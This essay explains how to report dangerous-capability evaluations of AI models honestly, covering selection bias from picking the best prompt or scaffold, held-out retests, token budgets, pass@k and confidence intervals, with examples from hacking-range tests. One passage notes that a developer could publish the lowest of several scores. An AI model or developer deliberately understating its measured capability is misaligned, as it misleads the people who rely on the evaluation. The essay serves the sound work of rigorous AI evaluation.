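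The comparison with medicine is imperfect. Statisticians can simulate a planned adaptive trial thousands of times to work out how often it would give a wrong answer, but nobody can do that for elicitation because the next change depends on what an evaluator happens to notice in a transcript. A dated plan makes the changes visible, but evaluators still need the held-out test set to get an unbiased score.

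A trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) shows why readers need to know which analyses were planned in advance. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory biology with or without help from language models. The pre-specified endpoint was completing the whole workflow, which 5.2% of people with a model did, compared with 6.6% of those without. An analysis devised afterwards pooled the individual tasks and estimated that people with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A newspaper that had only one of these results would report either that AI doesn't help novices or that it improves their success by 40%.

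The two results are compatible. The percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, and with so few successes the ratio between the groups could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8. The later analysis was worth doing because it uses more of the data and is more precise, though it doesn't rule out a doubling either. It deserves less weight than it would if the researchers had planned it, because they could have analysed the data in other ways too.

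### The dispute over forking paths

Evaluators can fool themselves even if they don't try several configurations and keep the best. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken compared data analysis to a garden of forking paths. A researcher looks at the data, makes one sensible choice in response and runs a single analysis, but would have made a different, equally sensible choice if the data had been different. The usual error rates are then too low, because they are calculated as if the analysis would have been the same whatever the data looked like.

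Something similar happens even when an evaluator tries only one fix and does not choose among scores. For example, an evaluator might read a batch of failed runs, see the model losing track of passwords, add a notes file and rerun the same tasks. The new score then comes from the tasks that suggested the fix, and a different batch might have drawn attention to another problem and led to a different fix.

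Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, replies that the problem goes away if researchers limit their claim to the test they ran. An error rate describes a long series of imaginary repetitions. If the claim concerns an analysis that includes the notes file, every repetition includes it too, and the analyses researchers could have run instead are irrelevant. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, applies this to a researcher who looks at a hundred correlations and tests only the largest. Rubin argues that the researcher can use the ordinary 5% threshold without adjustment if the conclusion concerns only that pair of variables, not the whole hundred.

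This defence addresses how often a test finds an effect that isn't there. A success rate is an estimate of size, and limiting the claim doesn't correct an estimate that someone picked because it was large. The score of configuration i can be written as s(i) = p(i) + e(i), where p(i) is its true success rate and e(i) is luck. The luck averages zero for a configuration fixed in advance, but it averages above zero for the configuration with the highest score, because good luck helps a configuration get the highest score. The 30% will therefore tend to be too high for configuration C, even if the evaluator makes a claim only about C.

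Even for error rates, the imaginary repetitions are a poor guide for someone reading the result. If none of the hundred pairs of variables were related, and the tests were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one pair passed the 5% threshold. A reader who sees only a pair that passed therefore learns very little from its passing. Rubin's 2020 article accepts that hiding relevant results can mislead people, and gives the example of a woman who takes a hundred pregnancy tests and reports only the positive one. His 2024 article attributes such harm to biased reporting and wrong interpretation rather than to an inflated error rate, but this distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release a model.

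Rubin is right about the score on the held-out test set. Once the evaluators have frozen configuration C, every run in the test uses C, just as in his imaginary repetitions. The test score needs no adjustment for the other three configurations they tried, and this would be true however many they had tried.

He also argues that a dated plan adds nothing if researchers justify their choices, publish their data, materials and code, and show that their conclusions hold up under other reasonable analyses. Evaluators can often test their conclusions this way. Alexander Barry, for instance, examined how different modelling choices affect time-horizon estimates in a note published by METR. But evaluators often can't publish the tasks or transcripts of a dangerous-capability evaluation, because these might help an attacker or end up in the next model's training data. Outsiders who can't redo the analysis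 need another assurance that nobody chose the scoring rule after seeing the scores, and a dated plan is an easy way to provide it. Rubin points out that a dishonest researcher can write the plan after getting the results and claim to have written it before. Evaluators can largely prevent that by giving a copy to someone outside the developer before getting access to the model.

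## Reporting a score when the best prompt or scaffold was picked from several

When a report gives only the best configuration's score on the tasks used to select it, readers have to guess how much of that score is luck. They can estimate how large the selection bias could be if they know how many configurations the evaluators tried and on how many tasks.

### Ten equally good configurations

Suppose evaluators try ten configurations, run each once on 50 tasks, and report the highest score. Unknown to them, all ten have a true success rate of 20%. Each solves ten tasks on average, but the number varies by chance, and the standard deviation of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8/50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

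If the ten scores vary independently, the highest will average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. For normally distributed scores, this multiplier depends only on the number of configurations, and it is 1.03 for four and 2.51 for a hundred. The highest score will therefore average about 20 + 1.54 × 5.7 = 28.7% (an exact calculation gives 29.0%), which is about nine points above the true rate only because the evaluators picked the highest of ten scores.

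The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations. With a hundred instead of ten, the best score would average about 35%. Adding tasks reduces the bias, but also slowly, because halving it takes four times as many tasks. With 200 tasks, the best score from ten configurations would average about 24%.

A developer who wanted a low score could also exploit chance variation, by testing ten near-identical set-ups and publishing the lowest score. The lowest of the ten averages about 12%, little more than half the true rate.

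In practice, evaluators usually run all the configurations on the same tasks, which makes the bias smaller. If the 50 tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores go up together, so only the luck that differs between configurations affects which one wins. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5 the winner averages about 26%, and with 0.75 about 24%. In the extreme case, every configuration solves the same ten tasks and fails the same forty, so all ten score 20% and picking the best adds no bias. Shared luck can still make all ten scores too high or too low, but it adds no bias on average.

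In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time. Roughly half of the noise in the candidates' measured gains was common to all four, partly because Hu and Tang compared them all with the same earlier instruction. If errors on hacking tasks are similarly correlated, testing every prompt or scaffold on the same tasks removes only about 30% of the bias from picking the best one.

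Retesting the winner on fresh tasks removes all of the bias from picking the best score. Its luck on the first 50 tasks doesn't affect how it does on 50 new ones, so its expected score there is 20%. The score from a single retest is still noisy and will usually fall between 9% and 31%.

### Configurations that really differ

Now suppose the ten configurations have true success rates of 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 40 and 60%. The mean is again 20%, but a user who finds the best configuration will succeed 60% of the time. An evaluator who reported the mean to avoid selection bias would understate that user's success rate by a factor of three. Reporting the highest score would add less than one percentage point of selection bias here, because the best configuration is so far ahead that it would almost always be the one selected.

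The spread of the scores helps distinguish these two cases. The scores of ten equally good configurations should have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, or less if their errors are correlated. In the second case, the standard deviation would be about 18 points.

Most searches probably fall in between, and then the spread of scores allows a rough correction. Suppose the scores average 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the winner scores 34%. The variance is 64, and luck accounts for 5.7², or about 32. Real differences account for the other half, so about half of the winner's 14-point lead is probably real, and a better estimate of its success rate is 27%. Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction. When they picked winners on only 16 questions, the winners kept between 1% and 51% of their lead over the average candidate on other questions, depending on the model and task.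 In one set of runs, the correction reduced the average overstatement of that lead from 5.0 points to 0.6. However, it was unreliable for a single search, and the simple formula corrected too little when a few candidates were far worse than the rest.

A report therefore needs to give the number of configurations tried, the spread of their scores, and the best configuration's score both on the tasks used to pick it and on fresh tasks. It might say, "We tried ten configurations on 50 tasks. Their scores ranged from 12% to 30%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The best configuration scored 30% on those tasks and 22% on 50 fresh ones." A reader can see that this search found little or nothing. If the scores had ranged from 4% to 62% and the best configuration had scored 58% on fresh tasks, the reader would know that the choice of configuration matters a great deal, and that an attacker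 who searches less will probably do much worse.

### What a retest can miss

Retesting the selected prompt or scaffold on held-out tasks is the most trustworthy remedy because it works however the evaluators searched. It also takes fairly few resources. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and one from late in the search on 64 questions that had played no part in the selection, using a tenth of the resources the search took. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But 5.7 points was still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

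A retest can also underestimate what a user could obtain, because the evaluators may have picked the wrong configuration. Suppose nine configurations each have a true solve rate of 20% and a tenth has a rate of 30%. With 50 tasks and independent errors, evaluators who pick the top scorer would pick the tenth only about 57% of the time. The chosen configuration's original score would average about 32%, slightly above the best configuration's true rate, and its retest score would average about 26%, below that rate.

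In general, the original score is on average too high (or at best correct) as an estimate of the best configuration's true rate, and the retest score is on average too low (or at best correct). *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) points out that no unbiased estimator exists for the best true rate among several noisy options. For a rule-out claim, the retest's underestimate is the dangerous error. Evaluators with enough resources should retest the top three configurations and report all three scores.

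### Repeating the selection by computer

Evaluators without fresh tasks can estimate the bias by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from the tasks they already have and repeating the selection on each sample. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, developed a version for leaderboards. With ten configurations and 50 tasks, it would go like this:

1. Make a table of which configuration solved which task.
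2. Draw 33 of the 50 tasks at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.
3. Find the configuration with the highest score on the drawn tasks, and subtract its score on all 50 tasks from that score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(33/50), because scores on 33 tasks are noisier than scores on 50, and subtract the result from the winner's original score.

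The usual bootstrap would draw 50 tasks each time. It is unreliable when configurations are nearly tied, because it treats small chance gaps between the original scores as real. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, which makes those gaps matter less.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction on 14 benchmarks by picking the leader on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The leader's score was too high by 2.38 points on average before the correction and off by 0.73 afterwards. The two largest corrections to full leaderboards, 3.07 and 3.86 points, were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Even on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, they estimated that the leaders' scores were inflated by 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 new records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

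On small task sets, the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect, because real differences between configurations are often about as large as the noise. It also takes each recorded success or failure as given, although an agent that succeeded at a task might fail on a second run. Most importantly for elicitation, it assumes a fixed list of configurations, because a computer can repeat the picking thousands of times but not the evaluator's reading of transcripts and writing of new prompts.

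Another approach is to split the tasks in half many times, each time selecting the best prompt or scaffold on one half and scoring it on the other, and average the results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, did this with prompts for eleven models answering maths and law questions. The common practice of reporting the best prompt's score on the questions used to pick it gave scores 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average.

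Only part of that gap is luck. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it mixes estimation error with the difference between the two rules for choosing a prompt. Their reference describes someone who chooses at random, with slightly better odds for prompts that score higher. A prompt that scored 30% is only about 10% more likely to be chosen than one that scored 20%, so the reference is close to the mean of all the prompts. Their results allow a fairer comparison, with a method that picks the single best prompt on half of the questions and scores it on the other half. The common practice gave scores only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this method. Using their reference to report a dangerous capability would risk understating it, as the mean did in the example with rates from 5% to 60%.

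### The best score as a function of search effort

An attacker might try two configurations or two hundred. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the best score that a person should expect after n tries, for every n up to the number actually run. The calculation uses scores the evaluators already have. The best of n tries is at most v only if all n tries score v or less, which has a probability of P(V ≤ v)^n. The expected best score is therefore

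Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n],

where the sum runs over the different scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of configurations that scored v or less.

For the ten configurations with rates from 5% to 60%, the chance that the better of two random tries is the 60% configuration is 1² − 0.9² = 0.19. Multiplying each score by its chance of being the better one and adding the results gives an expected best score of 28%.

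| Configurations tried | Expected best score (Dodge and colleagues) | Expected best score (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 29% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 10 | 51% | 60% |

The last column uses a correction from Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020). *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* proves that the original estimate is too low on average. The original estimate allows the same configuration to be drawn more than once, so it gives 51% for ten tries, even though trying all ten configurations would certainly find the one that scored 60%. The corrected estimate averages the best score over every possible set of n different configurations. Evaluators should use it for dangerous capabilities, where an estimate that is too low is a worse mistake than one that is too high.

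The curve can prevent a false comparison between models. Dodge and colleagues found that a simple text classifier had a higher expected score than a neural network when each got fewer than ten tries, but the neural network overtook it with more. Evaluators who tried only five prompts on each of two language models might similarly mistake the one that needed more prompts for the less dangerous one.

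The curve still includes selection bias. For the ten equally good configurations, it would rise from 20% to about 29% through luck alone. To avoid this, evaluators can also run all the configurations on fresh tasks, pick the configuration with the highest original score in each set, and plot its score on the fresh tasks. For equally good configurations, that curve would be flat on average.

It also assumes that people draw configurations at random from a fixed range of options. An evaluator who builds the fifth scaffold on lessons from the first four violates that assumption, as does a competent attacker. Dodge and colleagues make no claims beyond the number of tries run. When Tang and colleagues simulated searches with 50 tries, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time once n reached 20. With ten configurations, the top of the curve depends almost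 entirely on one or two of them, so it's more honest to print all ten scores beside it.

### Adapting to the same tasks step by step

In practice, evaluators usually write each prompt in response to the last result. This can overfit much faster than picking from a list, the case considered so far.

In a hypothetical test of 50 yes/no questions, nobody knows anything about the answers, so any set of answers has a true accuracy of 50%. An evaluator fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing coins and learns only the total score of each. The best sheet will score about 68%, but she can get a higher score by using all 100 totals. She reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that nearly all the sheets now match the answer key on slightly more than half the questions. Then she takes a majority vote on each question. The resulting sheet will score about 87% on average, but still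 only 50% on new questions.

Each score gave a little information about the answer key, and the final sheet combined all of it. Someone who rewrites a prompt after every score may accidentally do the same thing, because each edit they keep may have raised the score partly by luck.

Arora and Zhang (2021) summarise the theory in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. If someone designs t models in advance and tests them all on N items, the largest error grows in proportion to √((log t)/N). If each design can depend on earlier results, the error can grow in proportion to √(t/N). Going from ten configurations to a hundred multiplies the error by about 1.4 in the first case and by up to 3.2 in the second. The 3.2 is a worst case, and few evaluators will exploit their test set as efficiently as the coin-tosser did.

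*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a method for safely reusing a held-out set by limiting what analysts learn from it. Analysts work freely on the development data and submit each idea to an algorithm that controls access to the held-out data. If the idea scores about the same on both sets, the algorithm only confirms this. If the scores differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The number of ideas the algorithm can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number of times the analysts overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

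These guarantees are of little use with a few dozen tasks. Arora and Zhang give the error of such mechanisms as proportional to t^(1/4)/√N for t tries on N tasks. For ten tries on 50 tasks, that expression equals 0.25, or 25 percentage points, before multiplying by a constant.

A simpler idea from Dwork and colleagues is more practical, though it widens the margin of error. If evaluators receive only yes-or-no answers from the held-out set, such as whether a score exceeds 50%, then five answers can lead them to at most 2⁵ = 32 final configurations. The chance of being misled is therefore at most 32 times the chance for a single configuration fixed in advance. To keep that chance below 5% on 50 tasks, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires a margin of error of 25 points instead of 17. Evaluators who can write more tasks would do better to follow the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*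 (2021), which suggests keeping several test sets and turning each one into a development set after use.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, apparently without the severe overfitting that theory allows. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled images, and tested well-known models on them. As Arora and Zhang recount, error rates rose by as much as 10–15%. But they rose by a similar amount for models that predated ImageNet and so couldn't have overfitted to it, which suggests that the new images were simply harder. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the ranking of the models remained remarkably consistent. Roelofs and colleagues then examined about a hundred competitions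 on the website Kaggle, where entrants tune their models against a public leaderboard and the organisers hold back a second test set. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. More recently, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of the automated tuning runs it examined.

This is good evidence that people don't overfit as fast as they theoretically could. But the image studies had far more test items than agent evaluations do. The ImageNet test set that most researchers used has 50,000 images. If a model's true success rate is 20%, its score has a standard deviation of only 0.18 points on 50,000 items, compared with 5.7 points on 50 tasks, so luck raises the best of several scores very little on the larger set. The reassuring findings are also largely about rankings. A developer who has promised to add safeguards when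 a score reaches 50% needs to know the score itself, and in the image studies scores changed a lot when the test items changed.

The closest evidence on small question sets comes from Hu and Tang, who let models revise their instructions over 20 rounds, using the same questions each time to decide which revisions to keep. They preregistered the main study and ran it eight times in each of four settings. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. In a secondary analysis that adjusted for luck in the starting instruction's score, the gap was about 7 points with 64 questions.

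They also tested GEPA, a popular program that improves prompts automatically. Starting from an already good prompt and using 16 questions to choose among revisions, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Their tasks were classifying questions, sorting banking queries and solving school maths problems. None involved an agent working through a computer network, where randomness from run to run would add noise and probably make the bias worse. On the other hand, their program tried up to 80 revisions, while a human evaluator might try five and have a good reason for each. So the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle may not hold for a few dozen agent tasks. A long search seems likely to inflate the score by several points, but nobody has measured this well.

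Hu and Tang tried several rules that demanded stronger evidence before accepting a revision, and none beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Evaluators can still choose configurations by score, as long as they don't report the score they used for choosing as the result.

### Hidden variants and a change of harness

Two public leaderboards, neither of which tests dangerous capabilities, show how the missing figures can mislead readers. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out.

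On Chatbot Arena, developers could test several variants of a model privately, publish the best one and retract the rest. Singh and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with up to 50 variants, and showed that a developer whose models were worse on average could overtake a competitor who had submitted only one. Similarly, the best score among the ten equally good configurations averages 29%, which would beat a competitor's single entry with a true rate of 25%. The variants may also differ in quality, so the winner may be better than the others. Readers couldn't tell whether it was, because they didn't know how many variants the developer had tried or how the others had scored.

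With ARC-AGI-3, the information was public but did not reach readers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different harnesses (scaffolds). The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

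Each headline score is also the best of six, because ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Luck in picking the best level can't explain the gap between the harnesses, since the worst score with the adapter is 34 points above the best score without it. But the adapter's scores are so close together that it would be unwise to conclude that "high" effort (99.9%) is better than "max" (98.6%). Readers can make both judgements because ARC Prize published all twelve scores.

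OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that researchers reading the records of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, noticed that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. Retaining the reasoning and condensing old history raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's two headline scores for Astra come from a separate, semi-private set, so they also show the adapter's advantage beyond the games on which OpenAI found these settings.

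OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this score was widely compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistaken comparison. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

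The Astra score to report first depends on the claim. The score from the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. If these had been hacking tasks and the claim had been about what an attacker could do with the model, 99.9% would have been more relevant, because OpenAI offers both settings to paying customers and recommends using them.

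## Reporting token budgets, repeated attempts and feedback

Configuration C, which scored 30% in the invented test of hacking tasks, would probably have scored higher with longer runs and lower with shorter ones. When a run uses up its token budget, the evaluation software stops it and the scorer records a failure, even if the model was one command away from finding the password. A score is therefore specific to a token budget, just as it is to a prompt or scaffold. Without knowing the budget, readers can't tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or short runs.

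### What longer runs add

For a long time, token limits made little difference to hacking scores because models got stuck well before they ran out of tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular checked whether this was still true, using models released in or before November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organisation ran part of its private task set with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one step by the model). Both used some form of compaction, which condenses a run's earlier history so that the run can continue.

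The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so AISI would have recorded them as unsolved under a 10 million token limit. Older models also benefited from larger budgets, but less.

AISI's long runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 per run for easier challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few. A full evaluation costs much more than a single run because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

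AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. At the same pace, going from 30% to 50% would take nearly four more doublings, or about 650 million tokens per run.

That last figure is not reliable. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, rating their solutions against one another. The agents kept improving throughout that range, but each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance less at the largest budgets. AISI also says its own study covered only hacking tasks, couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

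### Drawing the curve

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI then tested a wider range of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, none of them about hacking. Every model had the same simple scaffold with compaction, a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens depending on the benchmark, and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. Each model ran ten times on each task. In five runs it learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. The team also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 hacking tasks and one simulated company network.

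For each run i, they noted the number of tokens κ(i) the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at a budget of t tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then:

S(t) = (number of successful runs with κ(i) ≤ t) / (number of runs)

One set of long runs is enough to plot the whole curve of success rate against token budget, because a run that succeeds after 7 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 5 million and a success at 10 million.

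McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each benchmark's usual budget with the score at their own, much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
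| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two smallest gains, on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, have different explanations. On SWE-Bench Pro the usual budget was already generous, and the team didn't quite double it. On HealthBench they multiplied the budget by more than 600 and the models still barely improved. The starting budget matters on the software tasks in general. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain, since it rests on twelve problems and McFadyen and colleagues give it as 11.7 ± 11.0 points.

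If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the same set-up could do with more tokens. To measure the rise, they take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to percentage points per tenfold increase:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y(cap) is the score at the full budget, and log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30. If configuration C scored 27% within 5 million tokens and 30% at its limit of 10 million, g would be 3/0.30, or 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a g below 1 point as weak growth. By that measure, all ten models they examined on the hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

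A single success can decide whether a curve counts as growth or a plateau. The threshold of one point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs at each, two successes during that doubling would put a curve above the threshold, but one would not. It helps to report the number of these late successes as well as g. A flat curve also doesn't prove that a capability is missing, because a different scaffold might have raised the success rate.

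### What counts as a token

Two evaluators can mean different things by a budget of 5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights tokens by cost, so an output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and a cached input token (text the provider has already processed) counts a tenth as much as a new one. Suppose new input has a weight of one, and an agent rereads 4 million cached tokens, reads 800,000 new ones and writes 200,000. It has used 5 million tokens by the first method and 1.6 million by the second. Agents constantly reread their own history, so large differences like this are likely.

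The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* could also check how much of their budget was left. A model with this information can work faster or submit its best guess before the budget runs out, while a model without it may run out halfway through a promising attack. A report should therefore give the limit, the method of counting and what information the model had about both. Many publications omit even the limit. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for the benchmarks they used, 42 gave no token budget and 28 didn't give the number of submissions allowed.

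### Crediting any correct submission

The curve counts a run as a success if any submission in it is correct. If a model receives no feedback and submits five different answers, the third of which is right, the run counts as a success even though the model abandoned the right answer and a user who trusted its final answer would have failed. Compared with scoring one submission per run, this rule can raise the score but never lower it. It resembles pass@k, except that the attempts happen inside a single run.

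McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission alone, which they say is arguably closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it, so the last submission was as good as the best.

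Oracle feedback, which tells the model during a run whether its submitted answer is correct, can raise the score much further. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first submissions were right roughly 24% of the time. Further submissions added 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 points with oracle feedback, which took the score to about 50%. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have answered by trying each option.

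Feedback made less difference elsewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the remaining three benchmarks, the team found no statistically significant effect of feedback on whether a run eventually succeeded. They could not make this comparison for hacking, because AISI gave oracle feedback in all of those runs.

Whether a dangerous-capability evaluation should give this feedback depends on what a real attacker would find out. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic when something outside the model can check the answer, for instance by running code. An attacker knows at once whether a stolen password works. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory may not learn for weeks which step went wrong, so a test that corrects the model after each answer would overstate how much it could help that person. Even for passwords,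 999 guesses is generous, since many real systems lock an account after a few.

Extra submissions also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked the language model that graded Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong submissions. In the worst case, that error rate would add about 0.5 points to the score over ten attempts and 4.9 points over a hundred, and a less accurate grader could inflate it substantially.

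If evaluators give credit when any submission is correct, the report should state that rule, the number of submissions allowed and the exact feedback the model received. For runs without feedback, evaluators can also calculate first-submission and last-submission scores from existing records.

### From one run to several

Repeated attempts raise similar questions when each is a fresh run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test on The Last Ones, a range (a simulated network for practising attacks). A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and 22 steps on average, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run.

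For a single run, the estimated success rate is 30%. To estimate the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, evaluators can use the standard pass@k estimator, which McFadyen and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. With n runs and c successes,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Ten runs contain 252 different groups of five. Mythos Preview failed seven times, and 21 of the groups consist entirely of those failures. The other 231 contain at least one success, so pass@5 is 231/252, or 92%.

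Putting 30% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 83%. That formula is correct when p is the true success rate. When p is an estimate, the result is too low on average, because an overestimate of p raises it less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

With only ten runs, neither figure is precise. The exact 95% confidence interval for the single-run success rate is 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, at least one of five runs would succeed about 30% of the time, and if it were 65%, at least one would almost always succeed. A headline of "92% within five attempts" should include that range.

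It also assumes that an attacker gets five attempts. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and AISI notes that models face no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. On a monitored network, an attacker who set off an alarm might not get a second attempt, which makes the 30% success rate for a single attempt more relevant. Where any failure would be serious, evaluators can report pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates both measures from ten runs at each of 500 tasks. For Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 3 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is about 7%.

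Small numbers of runs also make it hard to compare models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for the first version. But if two models each had a 45% chance of success per run, their totals over ten runs each would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. AISI had better evidence of an improvement from another range, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 runs and the first version had never completed.

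### Why a mean can't be converted to pass@k

As the example of configuration C showed, results with the same mean success rate can have very different values of pass@k. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time at each of two tasks. Its chance of at least one success in ten runs at each task is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, so pass@10 is 89%. If it instead never succeeds at the first task and succeeds 40% of the time at the second, the mean is still 20%. But in ten runs at each, it will almost certainly solve the second task and never the first, so pass@10 is about 50%.

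If the report gives the number of runs and successes for every task, readers can apply the estimator to each task and average the results. These counts take up little space and reveal nothing about how to solve the tasks.

Evaluators also need to report whether each run had the full token budget or a share of it. According to AISI, no model it tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each would therefore probably all have failed, whereas Mythos Preview completed the range in 30% of runs when each run could use 100 million. On the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, McFadyen and colleagues found that replacing one long run with ten short ones, at the same total budget, raised the share of questions solved from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same split slightly lowered the scores of three of the newest models.

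### Intervals when each task has several runs

Suppose evaluators run a model five times on each of 40 hacking tasks and it succeeds in 35% of the 200 runs. If they treat the runs as independent, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65/200), or 3.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 28% to 42%.

That interval is too narrow for a claim about hacking tasks of this kind. Runs of the same task share its difficulty, software and quirks. After four successes at one task, the fifth run will probably succeed too, so it adds little information about how the model would do at other tasks.

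Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and N runs at each, the variance of the mean score is

(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and w is the average variance of a single run at a given task. More runs reduce only the second term.

Evaluators can calculate the interval without knowing τ² by treating the observed success rates for the 40 tasks as the data. If those rates have a standard deviation of 0.38, the standard error is 0.38/√40, or 6.0 points, and the interval is 23% to 47%. The 200 runs give about as much precision as single runs at 63 different tasks. A developer whose threshold is a 45% success rate could rule out that rate using the pooled interval but not using the correct one.

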